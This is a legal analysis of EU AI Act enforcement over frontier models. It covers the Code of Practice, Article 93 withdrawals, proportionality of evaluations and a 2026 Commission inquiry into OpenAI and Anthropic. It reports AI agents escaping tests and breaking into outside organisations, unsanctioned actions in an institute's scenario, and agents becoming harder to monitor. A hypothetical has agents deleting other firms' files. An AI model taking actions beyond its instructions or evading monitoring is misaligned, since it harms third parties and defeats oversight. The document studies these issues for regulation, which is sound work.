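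Providers can choose how to show that they meet these duties. A provider that complies with a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the duties that the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, a provider may rely on the Code of Practice. Under Article 55(2), a provider that uses neither "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

This resembles the accountability duty in the GDPR, under which Luka lost partly because its impact assessment was undated. A provider outside the Code that could not explain its methods would probably breach the Act even if its model had never harmed anyone. But a missing explanation is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is, so it would not by itself justify taking the model off the market.

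*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that have signed the Code. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign it at all. Dawn (2025) reported that the Commission promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways would have.

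### The decision to release under the Code

The Act does not expressly forbid providers from releasing a model whose risks remain high, but the Code is stricter. Under Commitment 4, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to setting criteria for acceptable systemic risk, judging their model by those criteria, and deciding on that basis whether to develop it, put it on the market or use it. If the risk is unacceptable, they have to reduce it before going ahead.

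The criteria are based on tiers of capability. For hacking, a provider might put a model in tier 1 if it helps beginners exploit known flaws, in tier 2 if it finds unknown flaws with an expert's help, and in tier 3 if it can break into a well-defended network alone. The provider might decide it can safely sell a tier 2 model to vetted customers but should not release a tier 3 model at all. It also has to allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. If a model tested just below tier 3, the provider might therefore have to treat it as tier 3.

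The provider must explain its decision in a Model Report and send it to the AI Office before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The report must justify in detail why the provider considers the risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The AI Office does not approve the report, so a provider that hears nothing back cannot claim that the model has passed an official safety assessment.

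The Code also discourages the use of less advanced tests. In the introduction to its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. Hardly any test of a frontier model could do that, so in practice a signatory would have to use the better method. But this standard applies only to the choice of method, and the provider may still release a model with some remaining risk.

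If a signatory breaks the rule by releasing a model that fails the company's own criteria, the Commission cannot fine it merely for breaking the Code, because the Code is not law. But the company could no longer rely on the Code to show that it had met its duties under Article 55, and its own documents would be strong evidence against it. If the company had already written down that the risk was too high, the Commission would not need to persuade a court that the risk was too high by some official standard. The company could reply that its criteria had been too cautious, but it would then have to explain why it discovered this only when it wanted to release the model.

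This gives providers an incentive to set loose criteria, which they are less likely to break. To counter this, the Commission would have to argue that the criteria are too weak to count as mitigation under Article 55.

Companies that have not signed the Code do not have to follow its acceptance rule, but they must still assess and mitigate systemic risk. The Commission will probably compare their methods with those of signatories. This comparison can show that a company's methods are unusually weak, but a departure from the Code is not in itself an infringement, because the Act expressly allows other adequate means.

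### What the Commission needs at each step

The conditions that the Commission has to meet generally become more demanding as its measures become more intrusive, with one conspicuous exception.

| Step | Condition |
|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for classification |
| Request for information (Article 91) | For information beyond the provider's existing documentation, a need for it in order to assess compliance |
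| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The information received is insufficient to assess compliance, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risk |
| Mitigation measures (Article 93) | Necessary and appropriate, and an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level" |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Necessary and appropriate |
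| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent infringement, or failure to comply with the Commission's requests |

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel needs only a suspicion to issue an alert, though Article 90 requires it to describe the relevant facts and give its reasons. Like the three bee studies in Bayer, an alert can therefore justify an inquiry but not a restriction.

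The Commission can request information from a provider without suspecting a breach. Article 91 requires it to state the purpose of the request, the information it wants, the deadline and the possible fines. The provider must then supply the information, and may face a fine if that information is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. The Commission first used this power in August 2026. A formal request may follow months of discussion, since the Commission describes technical dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice".

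If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. A request for access under Article 92 must include reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission request access to the model's weights, its source code and the servers it runs on, including all the access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the testers do.

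The experts must be independent. When appointing them, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object in writing to an expert it considers biased or unqualified.

This access affects the evidence a court would expect from each side. After a full evaluation, the Commission could no longer excuse a weak case by saying that the provider held all the evidence. If the Commission had never asked for access, a court might ask why.

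### How demanding an evaluation may be

A request to test a model burdens the provider, so it has to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines how regulators could apply that requirement. Nine of the 22 authors work at the AI Office, which had organised workshops on the question, but all of them write in a personal capacity.

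They treat an evaluation as suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, test abilities relevant to the feared harm, and follow sound scientific methods. It should also distinguish between levels of ability, because a test that every model passes or every model fails provides little information. An evaluation is necessary if no other provides at least as much information with less burden. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the test, and how far it intrudes on the provider's business or its users.

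The balancing step weighs the information a test would provide against the burden on the provider. A more burdensome test is easier to justify if earlier evidence suggests the model is dangerous or if the provider has ample resources. Under the paper's approach, it would also matter whether the provider created the difficulty itself. A company that built its servers in a way that makes outside testing expensive would therefore have a weaker objection to the cost.

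To show how this works, they compare three sets of tests for a model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software:

| Evaluation | What the model faces | What the result reveals | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Artificial flaws, in code that the testers point out | Failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of danger | Low, because it is self-contained |
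| BountyBench | A wider range of tasks, in conditions closer to those of security experts | How far the model gets and how it fails | Higher, because testers must connect several systems and use more computing power |
| CyberGym | A larger and more varied set of flaws, which the model must find and exploit from start to finish | The most realistic and statistically most reliable result of the three | Apparently the highest |

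Each of the three provides a level of information that neither of the others can provide with less burden, so none makes the others unnecessary. The necessity test can therefore rule out a wasteful evaluation, but it can't determine how much the regulator should want to know, which is decided in the balancing step.

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with the least demanding test. If a model clearly fails an easy version of the task, it is unlikely to succeed at the real one, and the regulator can stop. If the model succeeds, or other evidence suggests a higher risk, the regulator can move on to more demanding tests until it is confident enough in its estimate. This is sensible, but it will probably save little work with frontier models, since the most capable models are the most likely to pass the first test.

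The authors admit that there is no clear method yet for deciding when an evaluation is proportionate. They ask researchers to work out how much information is enough and when two tests are equally effective, and they accept that the final choice will involve a value judgement. A provider could quote this admission in court. But the Commission can still give reasons without a formula. For example, it could explain that the model had passed HonestCyberEval, that this result proved little, and that only a more realistic test would settle the matter.

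Although the article concerns the burden of testing, not of withdrawal, it suggests how strong the evidence for a restriction would have to be. A model's success on HonestCyberEval would hardly amount to a "serious and substantiated concern", because the testers had shown the model where to look. Success on CyberGym would be more persuasive, especially if the testers had used the version on sale with its safeguards switched on.

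### The missing threshold in Article 93

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider, but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. A provider could therefore probably challenge a request to withdraw its model just as it could challenge an order.

To make a provider repair a faulty filter, the Commission must first evaluate the model and have a serious and substantiated concern. But to have the whole model withdrawn, it apparently needs neither. The only condition is that withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate", which applies to every measure in the article.

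On a literal reading, the legislature chose this: it wrote a condition into the clause on mitigation and left it out of the next clause, on withdrawal. There may also be reasons to withdraw a model that are unrelated to its capabilities. For example, a foreign provider might refuse to appoint a representative in the EU or to document its model, and a safety evaluation would not fix either problem. The weakness of this reading is that it makes the harshest measure the easiest to order, since the Commission could ask for a withdrawal even if it lacked the evidence to require a new filter.

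A second reading treats withdrawal as a last resort, available only where the conditions for a milder measure are met and that measure has failed or clearly would fail. This puts the article's measures in a sensible order, but the text does not link the clauses. The clause on compliance measures covers Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and the EU representative, but not the safety duties in Article 55. Under this reading, if a provider neglected those duties, the Commission would have to evaluate the model before it could ask for either mitigation or withdrawal. The provider could then delay both by refusing access, though it would risk a fine.

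A reading between these two is that "necessary and appropriate" refers to the general principle of proportionality, which binds the Commission anyway. Withdrawing a model would then have to pass the usual proportionality test and would need stronger evidence than a milder measure. Evidence too weak to justify requiring a new filter could hardly justify removing the model, so the Commission would normally need at least a serious and substantiated concern, whether or not the clause mentions one.

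Under a proportionality test, the Commission would not always need an evaluation before acting. Suppose attackers use a model to shut down a port, the police recover records of the whole attack, and the provider admits that it cannot repair the safeguard for three months. An evaluation would take weeks and add little. The last-resort reading would still require one, whereas proportionality would let the Commission act on the police records.

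This reading is the most convincing because it fits both the wording and the cases. Kadi II does not specify where the evidence against a named party must come from, and the risk assessment that Pfizer requires can be brief in an emergency.

Proportionality cannot make the power as predictable as a written threshold would. A provider might argue that a power with such vague conditions is not "provided for by law", as the Charter requires. Digital Rights Ireland shows that a measure can be invalid because it lacks clear limits, but that case concerned privacy, and courts give authorities more freedom when they restrict business activity. The argument would probably succeed only if the provider could also rely on a right such as freedom of expression.

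Article 93 also lets the provider use a structured dialogue with the AI Office to offer commitments that would reduce the risk. The Commission may make these commitments binding and close the matter. It need not accept them, but if it rejected a specific and credible offer, it would have to explain why withdrawal was still necessary. A provider that wants to keep its model on the market should therefore offer a concrete alternative early, with evidence that it works.

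### Acting before the case is complete

The procedural regulation of July 2026 allows the Commission to order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. It must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

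Danger alone is therefore not enough for an interim measure. If a provider had met all its duties and its model still turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead. In practice, this requirement may rarely prevent an interim measure, because the duty to mitigate systemic risk is so general that the Commission can often argue that a dangerous model's provider failed to mitigate the risk adequately.

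A provider could object that the Commission gave itself the power to order interim measures. The Digital Services Act and the EU's competition rules provide for such measures in the legislation itself, but the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models do not appear to mention them. The Commission adopted its regulation as an implementing act, under two provisions that let it set detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. An implementing act may fill in the details of legislation but not add powers to it.

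The Commission has two replies to this objection. Article 93 already allows it to have a model withdrawn, so the regulation arguably only adds a procedure for urgent cases. And in Camera Care, a 1980 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures that the legislation did not then mention, because its other powers might otherwise become useless. The objection is still serious, because keeping a frontier model off the market is far more than a procedural detail.

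The regulation sets no maximum duration for interim measures and does not say when the provider must be heard. However, Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Under those rules, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the provider at least ten working days to respond before taking it. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

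Providers facing a fine have more procedural rights. The Commission must send them its preliminary findings and give them at least 21 days to reply. The draft had allowed only 14, as the law firm CMS noted. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes with evidence. The provider can also see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the rest of the file without redactions, but they may not tell the provider what they read there. The right of access does not cover internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel.

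It is odd that the detailed rights apply to fines, because withdrawing a model may cost a provider much more. The regulation grants access to the file only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings on a fine. If the Commission asked for a withdrawal without proposing a fine, the provider would have to invoke Article 41 of the Charter to see the evidence. Kadi II suggests that the provider would at least learn the reasons and the evidence used against it, except for anything that genuinely had to stay secret.

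Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risks, Uuk welcomed the draft rules for providing "much-needed legal certainty" (*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026). The rules do provide this for evaluations and fines, but they give much less certainty about interim measures.

### Fines and the court's review

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider only if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act, supplied misleading information, refused access to a model, or did not carry out a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

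The Commission would probably bear the burden of justification for each element of an infringement, as it does in competition cases. But the provider's duty to demonstrate compliance still matters, because if Meta had to show that it used adequate alternatives to the Code and could not, the Commission could treat that failure as the infringement. The Commission would still have to establish intent or negligence, which should be easy against a company that had never tried to document its methods.

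Signing the Code can reduce a fine, because the Commission must take into account a provider's commitments under the Code. A commitment that the provider deliberately ignored could hardly count in its favour.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has unlimited jurisdiction over these fines, so its judges can cancel, reduce or increase them. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the Court can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, but its unlimited jurisdiction covers only penalties. Judges reviewing a withdrawal therefore decide only whether it was lawful. If it goes too far, they can annul it but must leave the Commission to find a milder measure.

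A provider should not ignore a withdrawal request and wait for the fine. Companies normally have about two months to challenge an EU act addressed to them. If a provider missed this deadline and the Commission later fined it for keeping the model on sale, it could probably no longer argue that the request had been unlawful from the start.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Under the Code, the provider chooses the risk tiers, the safety margin and most of the tests, and then decides whether its own model passes. The provider has a strong financial interest in that decision. Two companies with equally dangerous models could reach opposite decisions and both claim to have followed the Code.

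Defenders of this arrangement reply that providers hold the evidence. Providers know how they trained a model and where its safeguards have failed, and they can test it months before outsiders can. A regulator doing all this work itself would need many more specialists and would probably still start from the provider's data. The rules also make providers write down their reasons, which gives the AI Office something specific to challenge.

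The reply gives a good reason to make a company estimate how likely an attack is, since the company knows the most about its model. But that knowledge does not justify letting the company decide whether a given chance of mass deaths is acceptable. In Pfizer, the court left the decision about acceptable risk to politically accountable institutions. Under the Code, the company decides first, and the Commission decides only if it intervenes.

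Each provider also judges only its own model. Suppose ten providers each accept an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance per year that their model enables a catastrophic attack. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the models enables such an attack is about 1 in 1,000 per year. A public authority might find that too high even if it would have accepted any of the models alone. The Court of Justice allowed states to consider such combined effects when it ruled on Denmark's restrictions on fortified food.

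The case for leaving the first decision to providers depends on how firmly the Commission checks those decisions, and it is much weaker if nobody ever questions them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". She wants regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and to act before a major incident.

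The EU could instead have a public authority set the maximum permitted risk, while providers still run the tests and estimate the risk. Current tests cannot reliably distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, so a limit on capability would be easier to check than a numerical limit on risk. The authority could, for instance, prohibit providers from selling unrestricted access to a model that can carry out a complete attack on a hospital network without human help. Until the EU sets such a limit, the Commission will have to justify both its estimate of the danger and its view that the danger is too great when it overrules a provider.

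## The 2026 inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic: could a restriction be justified?

The Commission began questioning AI providers within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had disclosed that AI agents had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. An agent is a model that carries out a many-step task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reported that more than 700 agents built on two OpenAI models helped break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had hacked into three organisations.

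### What the Commission has asked

Reports differ on when the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better with *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), which reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent requests to more than 30 companies.

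Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she confirmed OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside experts should evaluate a model.

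On 9 October, the AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control and whether people can still monitor them, according to the European Commission. Virkkunen told the panel that the safety questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Five days later in Dublin, she said the AI Office had started enforcing the rules. She added that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

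Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests to the two companies as an investigation into the hacking. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

On 6 November, the Commission followed up with more specific questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies themselves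 sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

She also said the AI Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests and could open investigations later. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a formal evaluation of either company's models, an interim measure or a withdrawal. Uuk summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other campaign groups urged EU leaders to back every available step, including removing models from the market.

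Commission officials have described the companies' burden more broadly than the AI Act does. In September the spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that companies have to prove that citizens can use their services safely, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*. The Act requires providers to show how they comply with their duties, but not to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

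On 1 December Virkkunen said that providers must not keep developing, selling or using a model if its systemic risk is unacceptable. This rule comes from the Code of Practice, not the Act. Alto Adige published her statement in a report from the news agency ANSA, along with an identical copy marked as cancelled, so the wording is less certain than that of her October speeches.

### Whether the AI Act covers an escape from a test

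Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" concerning a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Lawyers who commented on the inquiry argue that the exclusion covers the incidents. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official disagreed, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. In the official's view, this had happened with Hugging Face.

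The wording supports the lawyers' reading if the provider never released the model. Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially for the first time, and a company does not supply a model by losing control of it. The exclusion in Article 2(8) also has no exception for tests that affect the market. Other laws still apply, so an escape may breach laws against hacking or give the victim a claim for damages.

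Under the last sentence of Article 2(8), the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this exception fits poorly with an agent that was supposed to stay inside a closed test network. The Commission could invoke it on the ground that an agent that breaks into a working website has reached the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system outside the laboratory to collect data on how the system performs its intended purpose. That describes a planned trial, such as letting a hospital try out a diagnostic tool.

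Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would seem pointless if the rules covered nothing that happens before release. The lawyers could reply that it refers to choices made during development that cause harm after release, such as training a model on malware.

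The most convincing reading lies between the two positions. A model that the company never sells remains outside the rules on models, even if it escapes. Once the company sells the model, it must be able to show that it dealt with the risks it discovered earlier, including any that an escape revealed. On this reading, the Commission could not fine a company merely because an unreleased model had escaped, but it could ask what the company had learned from the escape before releasing the model.

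The date of each test would therefore matter. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) named Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. If a company was already selling the tested model at the time, the exclusion in Article 2(8) would not cover that test, because it applies only before release. If the courts applied the rule on proof from Bayer, a provider that invoked the exclusion would have to produce records showing which version it had tested and when. The Commission would have to show that the provider had placed the model on the EU market.

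The companies' reports to the AI Office do not settle whether the Act covers their tests. A company may report an incident as a precaution, or because it affected a model already on sale, without accepting that the Act applies to its tests.

### A hypothetical order: would withdrawal reduce the danger?

The following order is hypothetical, as are the model and its provider. An agent escaped from a test and entered the systems of two European companies. The provider added safeguards and then released the model, which people in the EU can use through a chat assistant or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model). Under its own safety policy, the provider gives the model the highest danger rating for hacking. Some months later, the Commission uses Article 93 to have the model withdrawn from the EU market, and the provider sues.

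On suitability, the provider would argue that the order addresses the wrong danger, because the escape happened during a test that it could still run in California after leaving the EU market. Withdrawal would not make its test network more secure. The provider would add that if poor containment is the problem, the Commission should require better containment and, where the Act applies, impose a fine.

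The Commission would have to identify a danger arising from the model's use in the EU. It could cite the escape as evidence that the model can break into real systems and may go beyond its instructions. The provider would answer that the testers had told the agent to attack something and had switched off the safeguards that customers cannot remove. The Commission would then need evidence that the version on sale behaves similarly.

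Euronext reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran a fictional cybersecurity scenario 122 times with AI agents and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs (about 8 per cent). Anthropic's Mythos 5 agent was responsible for 17 of them. According to the institute, some agents had engaged in sustained, potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. Independent tests like this are stronger evidence than a company's own account, but the scenario was about hacking, so it does not measure how often the same agent would break rules while booking flights or sorting invoices.

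Even a very low rate of unauthorised access could matter. Suppose an agent enters a system without permission once in every 10,000 ordinary tasks, and customers in the EU give it 100,000 tasks a day. It would cause about ten intrusions a day. The provider might respond with 200 test runs without an intrusion. But when n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 200 runs that is 1.5 per cent, or 150 times the rate in the example. The provider would need about 30,000 runs without an intrusion, on tasks similar to those customers give the agent, to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000.

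This does not mean the provider must run 30,000 tests before selling the model, because the Commission must first produce solid evidence of a danger. But if the Commission showed that customers' agents had broken into other systems, a few hundred clean runs would be a weak rebuttal.

The order's effect also depends on who causes the harm. If European companies' agents intrude on other systems by accident, withdrawing the model from the EU should prevent many such intrusions. It would do much less against criminals. Someone in São Paulo could still subscribe to the model and use it to attack a hospital in Lyon, and a criminal in the EU might disguise their location. The Commission would therefore have a better case if it based the order on accidents rather than misuse, or if it could show that many attackers were customers in the EU.

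The provider would also object that rival models were still on sale. After Digital Rights Ireland, leaving them out of the order would probably not make it unsuitable, but the Commission would need test results that distinguished them from the provider's own, for example by showing that the rivals stayed within their instructions more reliably. The objection would be much stronger if the Commission had not tested the rivals.

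The case would be weaker still if the model's weights were public. Withdrawal could stop the provider from hosting the model and distributing new copies, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights could still run them, and websites outside the EU might keep offering them. The Commission would have to show that fewer new copies would still make people safer, perhaps because most customers lack the hardware to run the model themselves.

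### Comparing the milder measures

The table shows what each side would have to establish at the necessity step.

| Measure | What the Commission must show to justify going further | What the provider should produce |
|---|---|---|
| More testing while the model stays on sale | People could suffer serious harm before the tests end | A short timetable and full access for testers |
| Stronger safeguards | Users still get round them, or the model still exceeds its instructions | Outside tests of the version on sale |
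| Vetted access to hacking functions | Other customers can still obtain the dangerous help, or the vetting does not work | Clear rules for accepting customers and records of how it checks them |
| Limits on tool use | Customers can easily restore the tools | Evidence that the limits hold outside the provider's own products |
| Withdrawal of the model | No milder measure would protect people as well | An alternative that it can put in place quickly |
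| Recall | Existing customers' use is also too dangerous to continue | Evidence that an immediate end would cause serious harm |

More testing would give the Commission a better basis for its decision but would not protect anyone in the meantime, so it is most useful if the danger is uncertain and an error would be easy to correct. If customers' agents were already damaging hospital systems, the Commission could suspend the model during testing.

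Stronger safeguards often include filters that block dangerous requests and software that monitors what an agent does. Their value depends on whether the provider can still understand the model's behaviour, which is why the Commission asked about monitoring in November. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, four days after the platform disclosed the attack. A promise to monitor more carefully would hardly be enough for a provider with a similar record to answer an order, and it would have to show that its new system detects incidents the old one missed.

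Vetted access suits hacking because the people who most need the function, such as security teams, are fairly easy to identify. But it works only if the provider can separate that function from the rest of the model. A model that refuses to attack a network might still do so if a user breaks the attack into harmless-looking programming tasks. If independent testers could regularly get round the restriction this way, the Commission would have good reason to reject it.

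Limits on tool use would address accidents more directly. The provider could stop the agent in its own chat assistant from running programs, or require a person's approval before the agent enters another system. It has less control over customers who use the API, because the model can write a command as ordinary text and the customer's software can carry it out. The provider could forbid this in its terms and watch for signs of it, but the Commission would be entitled to ask how many violations the provider would notice.

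Withdrawal and recall differ little if the model runs only on the provider's servers. By analogy with the Act's definitions for AI systems, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also ends use by existing customers. The provider of a hosted model can do both by switching off access. If customers have copies, the provider might not know who they are, so recall could be impossible to enforce. The Commission would then have to show that recall would achieve more than withdrawal alone.

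A shortage of staff might justify the Commission in investigating only the most dangerous models, but it would not reduce what the Commission had to prove against the provider it chose to investigate. Soares reported in July that the AI Office had 38 people in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts, which depended on the EU budget for 2027.

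### What defenders would lose

The Commission would find the final weighing difficult, because an ability to find security flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Virkkunen acknowledged both uses in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, and said that advanced AI can create a way to exploit a flaw within minutes or hours, whereas a major vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market. A hospital's security team could use the same model to find the flaw first and repair it.

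A withdrawal limited to the EU might increase the danger. Suppose criminals use the model for 100 successful attacks on European organisations a year, 90 of them from outside the EU, and European defenders use it to prevent another 30. An order cutting off only users in the EU would stop at most ten attacks, but defenders would lose the model's help against 30. These figures are invented, but after the fipronil judgment the Commission would have to make this comparison.

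The provider would have to support its side of the comparison with examples of flaws that defenders had found with its model and missed with others. It should also say how long customers would need to replace the model. A list of companies that use the model would not show how much protection they would lose, since they might be able to switch to another model within a week.

The Commission could reduce these losses by letting vetted defenders keep their access. The provider might then argue that the Commission had conceded the point about vetted access and should not have withdrawn the model from everyone else. The Commission could answer that a few hundred supervised security teams pose a much smaller danger than millions of ordinary customers. That answer would be convincing if the danger came from agents acting by accident in poorly secured offices, but less so if ordinary customers could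 safely use the model with its hacking functions and tools switched off.

The losses would also include ordinary work unrelated to security. A court would probably give more weight to disruption at hospitals that had built the model into their patient care than to the provider's lost sales. But if strong evidence showed a serious danger, the Commission could answer that customers had a few weeks to change models, or that the withdrawal would end once the provider fixed the fault.

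### A company's own danger rating as evidence

The Commission might rely on what the provider has said about the danger. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, which is above "High" on the company's own scale. It began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

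Asked about predictions from within the industry that AI could wipe out humanity, Virkkunen said they might be part of companies' marketing. But she added that if a company says its system is very dangerous, it should not put that system on the market, cash.ch reports. Her second remark is appealing as common sense, but the first would make it harder to rely on in court. If the Commission cited a company's warning, the company could quote her view that such warnings might be marketing.

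A company's rating of its own model is useful evidence of what the model can do, because the company knows the model best and, marketing aside, has little reason to exaggerate a danger that could attract regulators' attention. Citing a "Critical" rating and the tests behind it would probably meet the Commission's evidential burden on the model's capability. If the provider claimed that the rating was wrong, it would have to explain why, for example by showing that the testers had made a mistake.

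A company's warning that its model is dangerous would not be enough to show that the version on sale is dangerous. The company may have tested the model without safeguards and then withheld the dangerous functions from most customers.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that OpenAI had first said it could not rule out the critical level. A company that treats a model as dangerous because it is uncertain about the risk has not found that the model is dangerous. Under *Pfizer*, scientific uncertainty can support a precautionary restriction, but the Commission must assess the risk itself rather than adopt the company's rating.

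Ratings are also hard to compare. Each company writes its own scale, so a model that one company calls "critical" could be less capable than a rival's model with a milder label. If the Commission withdrew models because of their labels alone, it could restrict the company with the strictest scale and leave a rival's more dangerous model on sale. The restricted company could reasonably call that inconsistent.

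It would also encourage companies to be less honest. A provider that expected to lose the European market over a high rating could raise its threshold, run easier tests or avoid writing down a worrying result. Other companies would notice the order even if the court later annulled it. The Commission depends heavily on companies' disclosures. Officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the hacking before it became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

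Defenders of using ratings could reply that the Act already punishes dishonesty. The Commission can fine a provider for misleading answers, employees can report wrongdoing through the Commission's whistleblower tool, and the Code requires signatories to record their risk assessments. A company that hid a dangerous test result would also risk much greater trouble if the model later caused harm. These safeguards work better against false statements than against a company that never runs the test that would have revealed a danger.

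EU cartel law encourages confessions by letting the first company to report a cartel escape a fine. The AI Act does not appear to offer model providers anything similar. An exemption from fines would help only partly, because the Commission cannot leave a dangerous model on the market as a reward for honesty. But it could promise to treat a high rating as a reason to test the model, and to base any withdrawal on the tests. Companies would then gain less by choosing a lower rating, since the tests could expose it.

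The Commission can reasonably ask a company to explain the apparent contradiction between rating its model as dangerous and selling it. If the Commission ignored ratings altogether, a company could advertise its model as the most dangerous ever made while selling it, then deny in court that the description meant anything.

The EU is starting to gather its own evidence. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has access to both models. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency is testing, and Anthropic has never made that model generally available. If ENISA broke into a test network with a version that customers cannot buy, the result would support the company's high rating but would still leave the case for a withdrawal incomplete.

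Earlier in 2026, EU regulators still depended on companies to offer them access, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out. Now that the AI Office can require access, a court would be unlikely to excuse the Commission for relying on the company's label instead.

### An order that would probably stand

In one variant of the hypothetical case, the model runs only on the provider's servers. Four European companies give agents routine office tasks, and within six weeks of the model's release, those agents enter other organisations' systems and delete files. The provider repairs its safeguards twice, but new intrusions follow.

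The AI Office then tests the version on sale with its safeguards switched on. In 2,000 ordinary tasks, the agent enters a system without permission 12 times, a rate of 0.6 per cent. Independent experts repeat the tests and get a similar result. Two rival models cause no intrusions in the same number of runs. By the 3/n rule, their intrusion rate could still be as high as 0.15 per cent, a quarter of the rate observed for the provider's model.

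The provider proposes to switch off the agent's tools, but the testers show that common software used with the API restores them within minutes. The provider admits that it needs about three months to correct the fault through further training. The Commission gives the provider ten working days to comment and considers the effects on customers. It lets vetted security teams keep using the model under supervision, limits the withdrawal to four months and promises to end it sooner if independent tests show that the repair works.

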